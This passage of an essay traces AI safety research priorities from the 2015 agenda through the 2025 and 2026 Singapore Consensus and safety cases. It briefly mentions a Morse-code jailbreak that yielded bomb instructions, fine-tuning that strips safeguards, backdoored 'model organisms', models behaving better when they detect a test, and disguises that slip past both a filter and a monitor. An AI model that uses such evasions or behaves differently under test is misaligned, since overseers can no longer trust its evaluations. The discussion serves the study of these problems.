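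This is a reasonable choice for a company that expects to build very capable general systems. The company already has commercial reasons to fix ordinary mistakes, since customers notice them. But whether a failure is a mistake or misalignment depends on what the system knew, and in the hospital example, the hospital and the developer may both be unable to find that out.

Other lists from the period give robustness a similarly modest place. O'Brien and colleagues, who surveyed experts from December 2024 to March 2025, made it one of 20 categories of technical research. The experts rated eight narrower areas as highly important but too difficult for $10 million over two years to make much difference. Some of these concerned understanding what happens inside models, and the rest were applied security engineering, such as access control and supply chain protection. This kind of security work,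 which the 2015 security heading included but DeepMind's three categories left out, was therefore still important and expensive ten years later.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Russell and Tegmark were on the eight-person committee that drafted it, alongside Yoshua Bengio and researchers from China and Singapore.

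The Singapore Consensus divides technical research into three areas. *Assessment* measures how likely and how severe a harm is. *Development* covers building trustworthy systems, and *control* covers monitoring them afterwards and intervening when necessary. Development has three steps. Engineers specify the behaviour they want and validate that it is the right behaviour, then design and build the system, and then verify that it meets the specification.

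The glossary explains validation as "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?" These are Boehm's questions, put in the past tense as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had done ten years earlier. The introduction to the development section also repeats the Weld and Etzioni quotation about society rejecting unsafe agents, which Russell and colleagues used to introduce their four headings.

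The Singapore Consensus does not claim to descend from the 2015 priorities document. It cites the document only in a passage on reward hacking, as one of four sources on sabotage by AI systems. It credits the three areas to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, and describes the steps of development as a "classic safety engineering framework". The two texts share authors, a quotation and an unusual verb tense, so the priorities document likely had some direct influence. But anyone trained in systems engineering could have arrived at the same steps without reading it.

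Some of the shared terms have changed meaning. In the Singapore glossary, "validity" is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and "validation" covers what "validity" meant as a heading in 2015. "Assurance" now means the whole process of determining whether a system works as intended, whereas in DeepMind's 2018 agenda it also included controlling a running system.

Verification changed the most. The priorities document introduced it as a matter of proof, whereas the Singapore Consensus accepts "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees". Verification therefore includes attacks by friendly testers, attempts to understand a model's internal workings, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to test whether their safety methods detect it. Formal proof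 is a special case, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that current methods can't provide such strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

The Singapore Consensus still includes proof in the design step, through the Guaranteed Safe AI programme. One of the programme's proposals is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. The Consensus acknowledges that this would work for only some abilities. A physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she can't do the same for how she recognises her mother.

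The document uses "robustness" in its narrow sense throughout. It covers the subject twice within development, first under training and then under testing, where it calls the adversarial part "security". One example is a model that gave bomb-making instructions whenever someone asked in Morse code, a flaw that people found only after the model's release. Another is a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but not among other self-driving cars. This failure comes from a change in the distribution of drivers and involves no attack.

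Robustness now also covers changes to the model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and a few dozen steps on harmful data are often enough to undo its safeguards. Limiting changes to the input, such as changes to pixels, doesn't prevent this. The 2015 definition of security doesn't fit well either, because someone who downloads a public model is authorised to have it.

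The border between development and control depends on what counts as the system. A separate filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a form of control if the system is only the language model, but building the filter belongs to development if it is part of the system. (The Singapore Consensus uses this example in a caption, but numbers the areas differently there, apparently by mistake.) Where the border falls matters less because the Singapore Consensus follows the principle of defence in depth, in which several imperfect layers of protection back each other up.

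The Singapore Consensus covers control in far more detail than the 2015 priorities document, with methods ranging from switches built into computer chips to the use of weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. It also cites Ashby's law, a principle from the early study of control systems that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as whatever it controls. For example, an operator who can only switch a power station off can't correct a fault that calls for a slightly lower output. The Consensus infers that how quickly humans think and how much detail they can follow naturally limit what they can control. It also calls for a numerical measure of "meaningful human control", a phrase the priorities document had left undefined, but doesn't propose one.

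A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), again with Russell and Tegmark on its steering committee. It keeps the three steps of development but adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which the 2025 text had covered in one paragraph at the end of the section on control. The contributors explain that misuse and malfunctions had grown so much that prevention was clearly not enough, and societies also had to prepare for failures. They add that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents. If so, part of the problem is that developers don't use those methods, which a list of research topics can do little to change.

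Another new concern is that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests. The people in charge may then struggle to understand the supervision. The 2026 contributors want research on how to verify it, which extends the 2015 heading of verification to AI supervisors.

### Safety cases

Google DeepMind and the Singapore Consensus both propose that developers combine all this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk. Engineers begin with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence, such as a proof, a test result or a description of who will respond to an alarm.

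The braking theorem could be part of a safety case for a car. The theorem assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s², and a proof checker does not test this assumption. In a safety case, the assumption is another claim that the manufacturer has to support, for example with tests on wet and icy roads. A safety case can therefore include arguments that φ holds and that ψ is the right requirement, neither of which a verification theorem provides.

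However, a safety case is only as good as the judgement of the people who read it. Unlike a proof checker, which rejects any invalid step, a reader may accept a weak argument because it sounds plausible. Test results are also easy to overrate. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

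Layers of protection require similar care. Suppose a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both. But if 4% of dangerous requests use a disguise that fools both, at least eight times as many get through. The Singapore Consensus recommends trying to quantify the joint success of several control methods, and this example suggests that accounting for shared weaknesses will be the difficult part.

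In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, the runs that produce the most capable models. A safety case at that stage can also cover harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But it is harder to write, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to rely on results from smaller models, forecasts of what the new one will be able to do, and evidence about the computers that will contain it. Forecasts can be wrong, so a useful case would also state which results during training would make the developer stop.
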